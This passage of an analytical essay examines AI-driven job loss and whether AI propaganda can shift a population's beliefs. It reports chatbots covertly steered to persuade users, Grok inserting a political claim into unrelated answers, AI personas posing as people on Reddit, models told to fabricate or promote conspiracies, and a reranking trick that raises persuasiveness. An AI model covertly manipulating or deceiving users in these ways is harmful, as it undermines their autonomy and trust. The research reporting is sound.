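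The speed of automation matters more for wages than how much work machines eventually do. Suppose machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks every year. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow in the long run if that percentage is below 18%. Faster automation speeds up wage growth until the rate reaches 9%, then slows it between 9% and 18%. Above 18%, wages fall to the machine's level and stay there. People end up with a tiny share of the tasks in all these cases, but they get rich if automation is slow enough. The 18% limit is the rate at which the model economy can add capital, which is far faster than any rich country manages today, so a realistic limit would be lower. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a less technical account of the same scenarios, also warns that wages may fall even without full automation if tasks are automated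 too quickly. If machines can do everything, however, wages collapse at any speed.

Speed also matters because retirements can absorb only a slow decline in jobs. If people work for about forty years, roughly 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year, so it can shrink at that rate without anyone losing a job. If it shrinks by 20% a year, most of its workers have to find other work, and many of them will be looking at the same time.

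However, nobody in Korinek and Suh's model is unemployed, because everyone works at whatever wage the market offers. A collapse in wages becomes mass unemployment only if minimum wages stop employers from offering the going rate, or if the pay is too low to be worth taking. Otherwise it produces a large population of working poor, who might be as angry as the unemployed but wouldn't raise the unemployment rate.

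### Executives and economists disagree about speed

The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In May 2025, he predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025). He also suggested that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. The top of that range would meet the definition of mass unemployment if it lasted.

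Other executives disagree, as Fairlie and Wu (2026) show in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs in question until December 2025, and that companies have used it as a scapegoat for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Sam Altman of OpenAI says AI has replaced fewer workers so far than he expected. All of them make money from AI, which could bias them either way, since predicting mass job loss makes their products look powerful and denying it helps keep regulators away.

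Economists who expect slow change argue that AI's macroeconomic effects depend on what share of tasks it affects and how much it saves on each, and that both are limited. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) cites Acemoglu, who used this reasoning in 2025 to conclude that the AI of the time would have modest effects over the medium term. His estimate holds only as long as its assumptions about what AI can do, and those have needed frequent revision.

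Firms have adopted AI fairly quickly. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. But a firm counts as a user even if only one manager drafts emails with a chatbot. The change that matters for unemployment is reorganising a business so that it needs fewer people, which takes much longer.

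The loss of entry-level jobs that Amodei predicts would not cause mass unemployment by itself. Atkinson and Yamco report in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that people aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the American labour force, and that the most exposed third of occupations accounts for about 16% of their employment. Eliminating half of those jobs would put about 0.7% of the labour force out of work. The true figure would be higher because entry-level jobs also employ older people, but unemployment would approach 20% only if AI also replaced experienced workers or employers stopped hiring on a much larger scale.

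### A collapse in hiring would be enough

Unemployment settles at the level where as many people lose jobs each month as find them. If *s* is the monthly rate at which workers lose their jobs, *f* is the monthly rate at which unemployed people find work, and *u* is the unemployment rate, then *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, so *u* = *s*/(*s* + *f*).

| Job loss per month (*s*) | Job finding per month (*f*) | Unemployment | Average time to find a job |
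|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 4% | 4 months |
| 1% | 12% | 7.7% | 8 months |
| 1% | 3% | 25% | 33 months |
| 8% | 24% | 25% | 4 months |

The last two rows have the same unemployment rate for different reasons. In one, layoffs have risen eightfold, but most people who lose a job find another within a few months. In the other, layoffs are no more common than before, but people who lose a job spend years out of work. Mass unemployment can therefore develop without a rise in layoffs.

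Mass unemployment would arrive more slowly if *f* fell than if layoffs rose. If *f* dropped overnight from 24% to 3%, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 12% after one year and 17% after two, and would take almost three years to pass 20%. If layoffs rose eightfold instead, unemployment would pass 20% within five months.

Central banks usually respond to weak hiring by cutting interest rates. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warns that this may not work against job losses caused by AI. If AI raises unemployment while the economy is booming, she says, cheaper borrowing might just add to inflation (Curran, *Cook says Fed may not be able to counter AI-driven job loss*).

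The formula leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so a falling rate can be bad news.

### What is happening to American jobs

American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). The forecasts it cites for 2027 range from 4.1% to 4.5%. These figures don't look like the start of mass unemployment.

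But the improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the labour force also shrank. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that about 900,000 fewer people were unemployed than a year before, but that the labour force had shrunk by a million. By those figures, which come from a survey of households, the number of people with jobs hardly changed. The separate survey of employers shows slightly better results, with about 70,000 new jobs a month in 2026. Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) puts labour force participation at 61.8% and attributes the shrinking workforce to retirement and President Trump's immigration policies. A broader rate, which adds discouraged workers and people stuck in part-time jobs, also fell, to 7.5%, so there is no sign of a large hidden group who have given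 up hope of finding work. AI is also creating some jobs for now, since investment in it has helped manufacturing and construction, but those jobs may not outlast the building boom.

Unemployed people are staying out of work for a worryingly long time. In November, they had been looking for an average of 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found in June that employers were hiring at close to the lowest rate since 2013, while layoffs and resignations had fallen even faster. In the formula, *s* and *f* have both dropped. If *s* fell from 1% to 0.67% and *f* from 24% to 16%, unemployment would still be 4%, but the average search would last six months instead of four.

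*The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) confirms this pattern with survey data that follow people in and out of work. It attributes almost all of the recent rise in long-term unemployment to people leaving unemployment more slowly. The gap between people who have just lost a job and people who have been looking for more than six months has also widened, which had previously happened only in recessions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that long-term unemployment has been stable since August 2025, but that it makes up a larger share of unemployment than before the pandemic for most age and education groups.

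Records of unemployment benefits make the job market look better than it is. Macaluso (2026), in *What Unemployment Insurance Claims Can — and Cannot — Tell Us*, calculates that 15.2% of claimants left the rolls each week in 2022, but only 11.7% did in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share who left because their benefits ran out more than doubled, to 7.3% of exits. These people are no longer counted, even though they haven't found a job. Only a quarter to a third of unemployed Americans draw benefits, and most new graduates haven't worked enough to qualify. The same limits apply to the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* of Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), which uses benefit claims to track AI-related job loss in that state.

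### Young people in exposed jobs

The most-discussed evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from Stanford. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, finds no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

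Several details fit an AI explanation. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines cluster in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on practice. The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and rising interest rates.

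But they are careful about the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it emerged before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring vary with the method. Growth in less exposed occupations also widens the gap, so a 19% shortfall doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If the gap kept growing by about four points a year, it would reach roughly 35% by mid-2030. That would be a serious problem for young people, but well short of the half that Amodei predicted.

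Payroll records also don't show what happened to the people employers didn't hire. A would-be programmer might be unemployed, in graduate school or working in a restaurant. Fairlie and Wu partly fill this gap with the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They study people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education, focusing on June, July and August, when this group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu find no such spike compared with the previous four summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking raises the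 rate by nearly two percentage points, but there is still no significant increase in 2026.

This is good evidence against a sudden crisis but weaker evidence against small effects. The survey includes a limited number of recent graduates, so a modest rise in their unemployment could be hard to distinguish from random variation. If AI also hurt older graduates, comparing the two groups would understate the harm. The unemployment rate also misses graduates who wanted to be analysts but now serve coffee, because they count as employed. Fairlie and Wu do find some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations where people can work remotely.

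That last point probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the Stanford results. Young people's employment in exposed occupations can fall without raising unemployment if they find other work. Atkinson and Yamco, who also use the household survey, find that the drop in young people's employment in these occupations comes mainly from fewer people entering them from outside the workforce. Even if every missing worker had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025.

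### Is AI making it harder to find work?

Unemployment has nevertheless risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers, according to Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, November 2026). Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they aren't losing jobs any faster, which is how mass unemployment would begin if it came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

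Studies like this miss some of the people most likely to suffer, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. Atkinson and Yamco point out that a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer won't be counted as an unemployed programmer. If her last job was waitressing, the survey would list her as an unemployed waitress.

*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that the chance of finding a job has fallen less for new entrants than for people who lost or left one, which fits awkwardly with the focus on the young. The biggest fall was among people with stable work histories, whose monthly job-finding rate dropped by 13 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025, against 2 points for people who move in and out of work more often. In the recession after the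 2008 financial crisis, the falls were 19 and 10 points. Experienced workers may therefore be safe from AI only while they keep their current jobs. Few of them are losing those jobs now, which would explain why the Stanford data show no damage.

In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso break down the fall in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026 by workers' exposure to AI. Workers with little exposure account for about half of the fall, and highly exposed workers for at most a third. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is an important cause but not the main one. Even a third may overstate AI's effect, because the exposed occupations include programmers, engineers and financial analysts, who could struggle for other reasons, such as a slump in technology hiring. The only similar gap they find between more and less exposed workers opened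 in the early 2000s. They link it to the spread of personal computers, but the dot-com bubble also burst then. Their measure of exposure comes from AI patents and predates ChatGPT, so it may put some occupations in the wrong group.

The weak job market has other explanations too. Employ America, a think tank, argues that unemployment rose before 2026 partly because more people aged 30 to 64 joined the labour force, and that real weakness was mostly among the under-30s. According to Kaymak's research, as reported by Business Journal Daily, young graduates' advantage over people with only a high school diploma has been shrinking since about 2000, so generative AI can't have started that trend.

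My best reading of the formula would put the United States a long way from mass unemployment.

With *s* at 1%, unemployment reaches 20% only if *f* falls by five-sixths, from 24% to 4%. The rate at which benefit claimants leave the rolls, a rough guide to *f*, has fallen by about a quarter since 2022, and AI probably caused less than half of that decline.

### Europe and the outsourcing countries

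Danish records show individual workers in more detail than American records do. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched survey answers from about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots earned about as much and worked about as many hours as those who didn't, and the results rule out average effects of more than about 2%. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict employment law doesn't explain the result. But the data stop in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own, and the survey leaves out people who never found work in these occupations. In countries such as France and Italy, where dismissing permanent staff is harder, we should expect any damage to appear first among young people looking for a permanent job.

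Countries that sell office work to foreign companies could be in a worse position. In the task model, cheaper production creates demand for labour elsewhere in the economy. But when an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, workers in the Philippines lose their jobs while most of the savings go to the bank and its customers, so the new jobs those savings pay for may be in the United States.

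The direct job losses from an outsourcing collapse would still be limited. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.8 million people, less than 4% of the country's labour force, though it brings in about 8% of national income and supports many other jobs through its workers' spending. India's technology industry employs more than 5 million people, only about 1% of its workforce. In July 2025 its largest firm, Tata Consultancy Services, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, and its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills rather than AI. A collapse would hurt Manila and Bangalore badly, but would not by itself bring either country close to 20% unemployment. The losses also wouldn't appear in American statistics, because call-centre workers in Manila are not on American payrolls or eligible for American benefits.

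## Can AI-made propaganda change what a population believes?

Step 2 of the argument, that AI makes persuasive political content cheap and abundant, is already partly true. AI has made messages almost free to produce, but anyone who wants to turn a population against its government must also get people to see the message, change what they think, and get enough of them to act. Researchers have learned a lot about those last three tasks since 2024, and their results give more cause for alarm about AI's effect on one person in one conversation than about its effect on a whole country.

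### Cheap to make, expensive to show

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call from what sounded like President Biden, telling Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The voice was a deepfake, an AI imitation of a real person (Michigan Public, 2024). The man who made the recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Text is even cheaper. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, a 500-word article costs less than a cent. A million different articles would cost about $7,000, compared with $50 million for freelancers paid $50 per article.

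Small campaigns probably gain the most from AI-made ads. A consultant told the news site NOTUS that AI suits campaigns that need many digital ads but don't have $200,000 to produce them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* calls distribution the key bottleneck for influence operations and points out that AI doesn't make it cheaper. If a campaign spent $200,000 making its ads and $5 million on airtime, free production through AI would save it less than 4% of its budget.

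Unpaid distribution is also limited, because more articles and phone calls don't give people more time to read or listen. The company Civox made hundreds of thousands of AI robocalls for about a dozen American campaigns in spring 2024. According to The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024), fewer than one in ten people picked up, and most people who answered one candidate's calls hung up within seconds.

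The bigger change is that AI can respond to a person's arguments. Campaigns used to need volunteers or paid canvassers to talk with voters one-to-one, which limited how many conversations they could have. Software can hold a million at once, if that many people are willing to talk to it.

### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and then rated the statement again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but most continued, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. In the average condition, opinion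 moved by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

The researchers also varied almost everything about the persuader to see what made it more effective:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
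| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Post-training is how developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text. For the third row, the researchers trained one model to predict which replies change minds, then had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at every turn and send the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o. A propagandist with a modest budget could do the same with an open model, and no AI company would be able to refuse.

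The last row is surprising because many fears about AI propaganda, including Kasirzadeh's story about 2040, depend on messages that fit each person's weaknesses. Here the models had people's starting opinions, their reasons for them and sometimes their age, politics and party, but this information hardly helped. Emotional and moral techniques from persuasion research did no better than facts, and some did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims mattered more, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

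Fact-checkers and a model whose ratings closely matched theirs judged 81% of all the claims accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every setting tuned for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out disagreeing. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them false.

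But the falsehoods don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more convincing. So even a perfectly effective rule against lying would do little to reduce a chatbot's power to persuade.

People's views of candidates are harder to change than their views on issues. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video ads in earlier elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies,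 describes the effects on candidates as less consistent than those on issues, which were around 10 points.

Some of the effect lasts. A month after one of the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained.

### Getting people to act

To threaten political order, propaganda has to change what people do, not just how they answer surveys. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign a petition for the cause, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and accept future messages. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

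A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also made people more likely to donate to the organisation behind it. These effects are as large as those of many face-to-face and direct-message campaigns, though the comparison is rough because the other studies vary widely.

The techniques that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it. Hackenburg and colleagues report no correlation between the two effects across their conditions, but the second experiment had only eight conditions, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. More convincing evidence that the two effects differ is that opinions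 changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who did.

Someone who has just lost a job to AI may already believe the government has failed them and need only a push to act. These experiments found that kind of influence to be strong. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk. No experiment has tested whether a chatbot can get people to join a strike or a riot, and none is likely to.

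### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All these participants had agreed to a political conversation with an AI and were paid for it. In ordinary life, a propagandist has to get the conversation started, and could do so by controlling a chatbot that people already use. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once, but a subtler version might have gone undetected.

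Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of a universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unbiased chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

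| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a yes-or-no ballot question | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If you lined up 100 people in order of their support for a basic income, a change of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about 64th place, and a change of 0.034 to about 51st. The one-point change on the ballot question was too small to distinguish from zero.

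Much of the difference is due to how rarely a basic income came up. The researchers had chosen the subject because it connects to work, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Yet after five weeks, only a third of the treated group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and a set of suggested topics to the chatbot, and by the end 60% had seen it mentioned.

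Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. The biased instructions increased the share of people who heard the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a real argument does. Both models were capable of persuading people, since each changed opinions on a basic income by more than half a standard deviation in a separate survey.

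But the comparison is somewhat unfair to covert persuasion. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, while most of the covert remarks were days or weeks old. If the overt effect faded as it did in the British experiment, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which would be around four times the covert effect instead of ten times.

Users also rated the biased chatbot as slightly more biased, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would have more influence but would also be easier to catch, particularly if outsiders regularly asked its chatbot the same questions and compared the answers. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train the model to be more persuasive or feed it slanted sources.

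Mass unemployment would probably give such a chatbot more openings. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5%, and both shares would rise if millions of people lost their jobs. But the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many persuasive remarks as the third with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further. More of the same weak persuasion might therefore not change opinions much.

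### From one person to an electorate

The effect on a whole electorate is the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation, multiplied by how far it moves them and by how much of the change lasts. If 5% of voters have a conversation that moves them 21 points, the electorate as a whole moves about 1 point at first (0.05 × 21). The last column below assumes that 40% of the effect remains a month later, as in the British experiment.

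| Share of voters who have the conversation | Change straight afterwards | Change a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 8% | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 25% | 5.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 10.5 points | 4.2 points |

The 8% row represents the share of American adults who told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, as *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports. Even if every one of those conversations had been a determined attempt at persuasion, the result would have moved by less than two points. But people mostly asked chatbots factual questions, such as when the election was. Requests for advice on how to vote made up only about 0.01% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in late September 2026.

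The real figures would be smaller for several other reasons. The 21 points come from a subject on which few people have firm views. Everyone in that experiment heard arguments against their own position, whereas a campaign with one message would waste some conversations on people who already agreed. Rival campaigns would use the same tools and cancel part of each other's effect.

A change of one percentage point can decide a close election, so campaigns have good reason to use AI propaganda. But it is far too small to turn a contented country against its institutions. To do that, AI would have to hold long conversations with a large share of the population, week after week, and only a government or a company with a very popular chatbot could currently arrange it. Mobilisation is more worrying, because unrest doesn't need a majority. If a conversation reaches 5% of adults and leads an extra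 20% of them to act, another 1% of all adults act. In the United States that is well over two million people, though far fewer would do anything riskier than sign a petition.

### What happened in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns ran the first large test of AI advertising in 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign ads, had found 33 AI ads, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September. Amos's *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (2026) reports that spending had passed $137 million by mid-October. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the final total and attributes 90% of the ads to groups affiliated with the Republicans.

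That was more than 3,000 times the amount in the previous election cycle, but the earlier amount was only about $60,000. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending on all political ads at over $7 billion by the end of October, so the known AI ads accounted for less than 3% of it. The true share was higher, because researchers can't always tell when an ad uses AI and most of the ones they found carried no disclaimer. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) puts the share of AI videos without a disclaimer at more than 70%.

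Many of the ads weren't meant to fool anyone. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, appeared as a gladiator. Other ads were more deceptive. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked politicians of the year, but he won.

The Republicans bought most of the AI ads and lost heavily across the country. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) concludes that the ads didn't persuade voters, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. Talarico may have won by less than he would have without the deepfakes. Political ads usually have small effects, and the results of a national election can't reveal a small effect in either direction. The results do show that AI ads aren't powerful enough to rescue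 a party in a bad year. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* says that AI ads may even backfire, and mentions the criticism Andrew Cuomo received for using them against Zohran Mamdani in New York.

These ads were also one-way messages, the weaker format in the British experiments, so we can learn little from the midterms about persuasive conversations. Those may come next, as a Republican operative told Axios in April that AI agents would eventually phone voters and try to persuade them (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). If voters respond as they did to Civox in 2024, most won't stay on the line.

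The earlier elections of 2024 gave similar results. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) cites a count of just 27 viral pieces of AI content across the British, French and European Union elections that summer. In the United States, only 6% of nearly 1,000 examples of election misinformation involved generative AI. Image and video tools have improved greatly since, so these figures are a poor guide to how common AI fakes are now. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* also warns that researchers saw only a small part of what campaigns did.

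### Foreign operations and swarms

Governments that run covert campaigns abroad care less about embarrassment than candidates do, and they don't need voters to like the messenger. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) studies a website with ties to Russia that started using AI tools to write its articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the old ones. AI therefore let a real propaganda operation expand without becoming less persuasive. This is good evidence for the first half of step 2, but it doesn't show whether more people changed their minds.

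The propaganda operations that companies have caught mostly failed to find an audience. In August 2024, OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and comments about the American election. OpenAI reported that most of the operation's social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. CTech describes similar findings from Microsoft, Meta and Google that year. But these reports cover only the operations that companies detect, and more skilled operations are harder to detect.

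*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) warns about swarms of AI personas, which are more capable than old-fashioned bot networks. Those networks are easy to spot because they post the same message from many accounts. In a swarm, each persona has its own history, memory and style. The personas can work towards a shared goal with little human supervision, join communities, test which messages get a response and adjust. They may not need to win any arguments, because a real person may conclude that most people think the government is finished if thousands of apparently independent people seem to think so.

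A swarm could also at least partly solve the distribution problem. Social media algorithms promote posts that attract replies and likes, and the personas can reply to and like one another. AI would then help propaganda get seen, contrary to what the sceptics' argument assumes. But a swarm still needs thousands of accounts that survive a platform's checks, and real people who pay attention to them.

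Schroeder and colleagues are making a forecast, and they don't report any swarm that has changed a country's politics. In the closest thing to a field test, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum, under invented identities that included a trauma counsellor. The experiment drew wide criticism because its subjects hadn't consented. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments over several months without other users exposing them, so AI personas can pass as people in a busy discussion. The experiment is weak evidence about persuasion elsewhere, because people use that forum to have their opinions challenged.

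### Is demand the real limit?

*Misinformation Reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes the best-known case against worrying about AI-made misinformation. It responds to fears that AI will increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of misinformation. On quantity, it argues that false stories were already plentiful and that most people see few of them because they don't look for them. A small group with strong partisan views or deep distrust of institutions reads most of these stories and already has all it can use. On quality, the paper argues that propagandists could already make convincing fakes but usually didn't bother. On personalisation, it judged that there was little evidence that tailoring misinformation to each person works.

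Later evidence supports most of this. Personalisation added less than half a point in the British experiments. Quantity rose in 2026 without any obvious effect on the results. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue, as reported in Reason, that successful misinformation is aimed at people who already agree with it and don't demand sophisticated fakes.

The sceptics were less prepared for how well AI does in conversation. A chatbot that can answer every objection with five more facts is a new kind of propaganda. By Simon, Altay and Mercier's reasoning, though, it still needs people who want to use it, and the eight-week experiment found few.

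There are two better replies to the sceptics. The first builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's own point. If propaganda mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and AI is best at getting those people to act, then AI propaganda could be dangerous even if it converts few people. The main evidence for this comes from the petition experiments, which are limited to small, safe actions.

The other reply is that demand can change. People who are secure and busy ignore most political content, but someone who has been out of work for a year has more time and more reason to wonder who is responsible. Demand could also fall, as newspaper reading did in Marienthal. None of the experiments took place in a country near mass unemployment, so we can't learn from them how people would respond under those conditions. The sceptics' case therefore gives good grounds for doubting that propaganda alone can destabilise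 a country in ordinary times, but much weaker grounds for dismissing its interaction with job loss in step 3.

### When people stop believing true things

AI could do harm without convincing people of any particular claim. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry that voters will fall for fakes and that they will start to doubt what is real. Some sign of this doubt appeared in 2024, when social media users were more likely to mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones than the reverse.

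A simple calculation shows why general distrust might matter more than false belief. Suppose someone sees 95 true political stories and 5 false ones in a month, and believes 60% of the true stories and 30% of the false. If AI doubles the number of false stories, this person believes one or two more of them. If AI instead makes this person 10 percentage points less likely to believe any given story, they believe nine or ten fewer true ones. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier made a similar argument in 2022 for putting more effort into building trust in reliable news. This calculation treats every belief as equally important, but one false belief, such as that the last election was stolen, could do more damage than disbelieving ten true stories.

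Politicians can exploit distrust by dismissing true evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five experiments in which more than 15,000 Americans read or watched reports of real scandals. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation gained support when the evidence was written, but not when it was on video. The researchers collected their data before AI could make convincing video cheaply, so the tactic may now work against video too.

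Distrust would mainly affect how well a society responds to a crisis. A government that needs to explain a new tax or a relief programme will struggle if people assume its figures are invented. The same distrust hinders revolutionaries, who also need people to believe them, so it is more likely to paralyse a government than to cause an uprising.

Some of the distrust may come from the warnings themselves. The report *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could reduce people's trust in democracy and their satisfaction with it. If so, telling everyone that nothing they see is real may help propagandists.

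### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

People can also use persuasive conversations with AI to correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. They then discussed it with GPT-4, which answered their specific points. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Psychologists had often assumed that facts can't change such beliefs because people hold them to satisfy emotional needs.

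Later research supports this result. Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs even when people think they are talking to a human. Velez and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, which is rather more than the overt conversation in their own study changed opinions on a basic income.

In a 2026 follow-up, Costello and other colleagues told a model to argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief in the theory about as much as a debunking model lowered it. But the model became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

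Debunking faces the same shortage of willing listeners as propaganda does. Researchers recruited and paid the believers in these trials, but outside a trial, someone convinced that the government is hiding the true cause of the layoffs has little reason to ask a chatbot for counterarguments.

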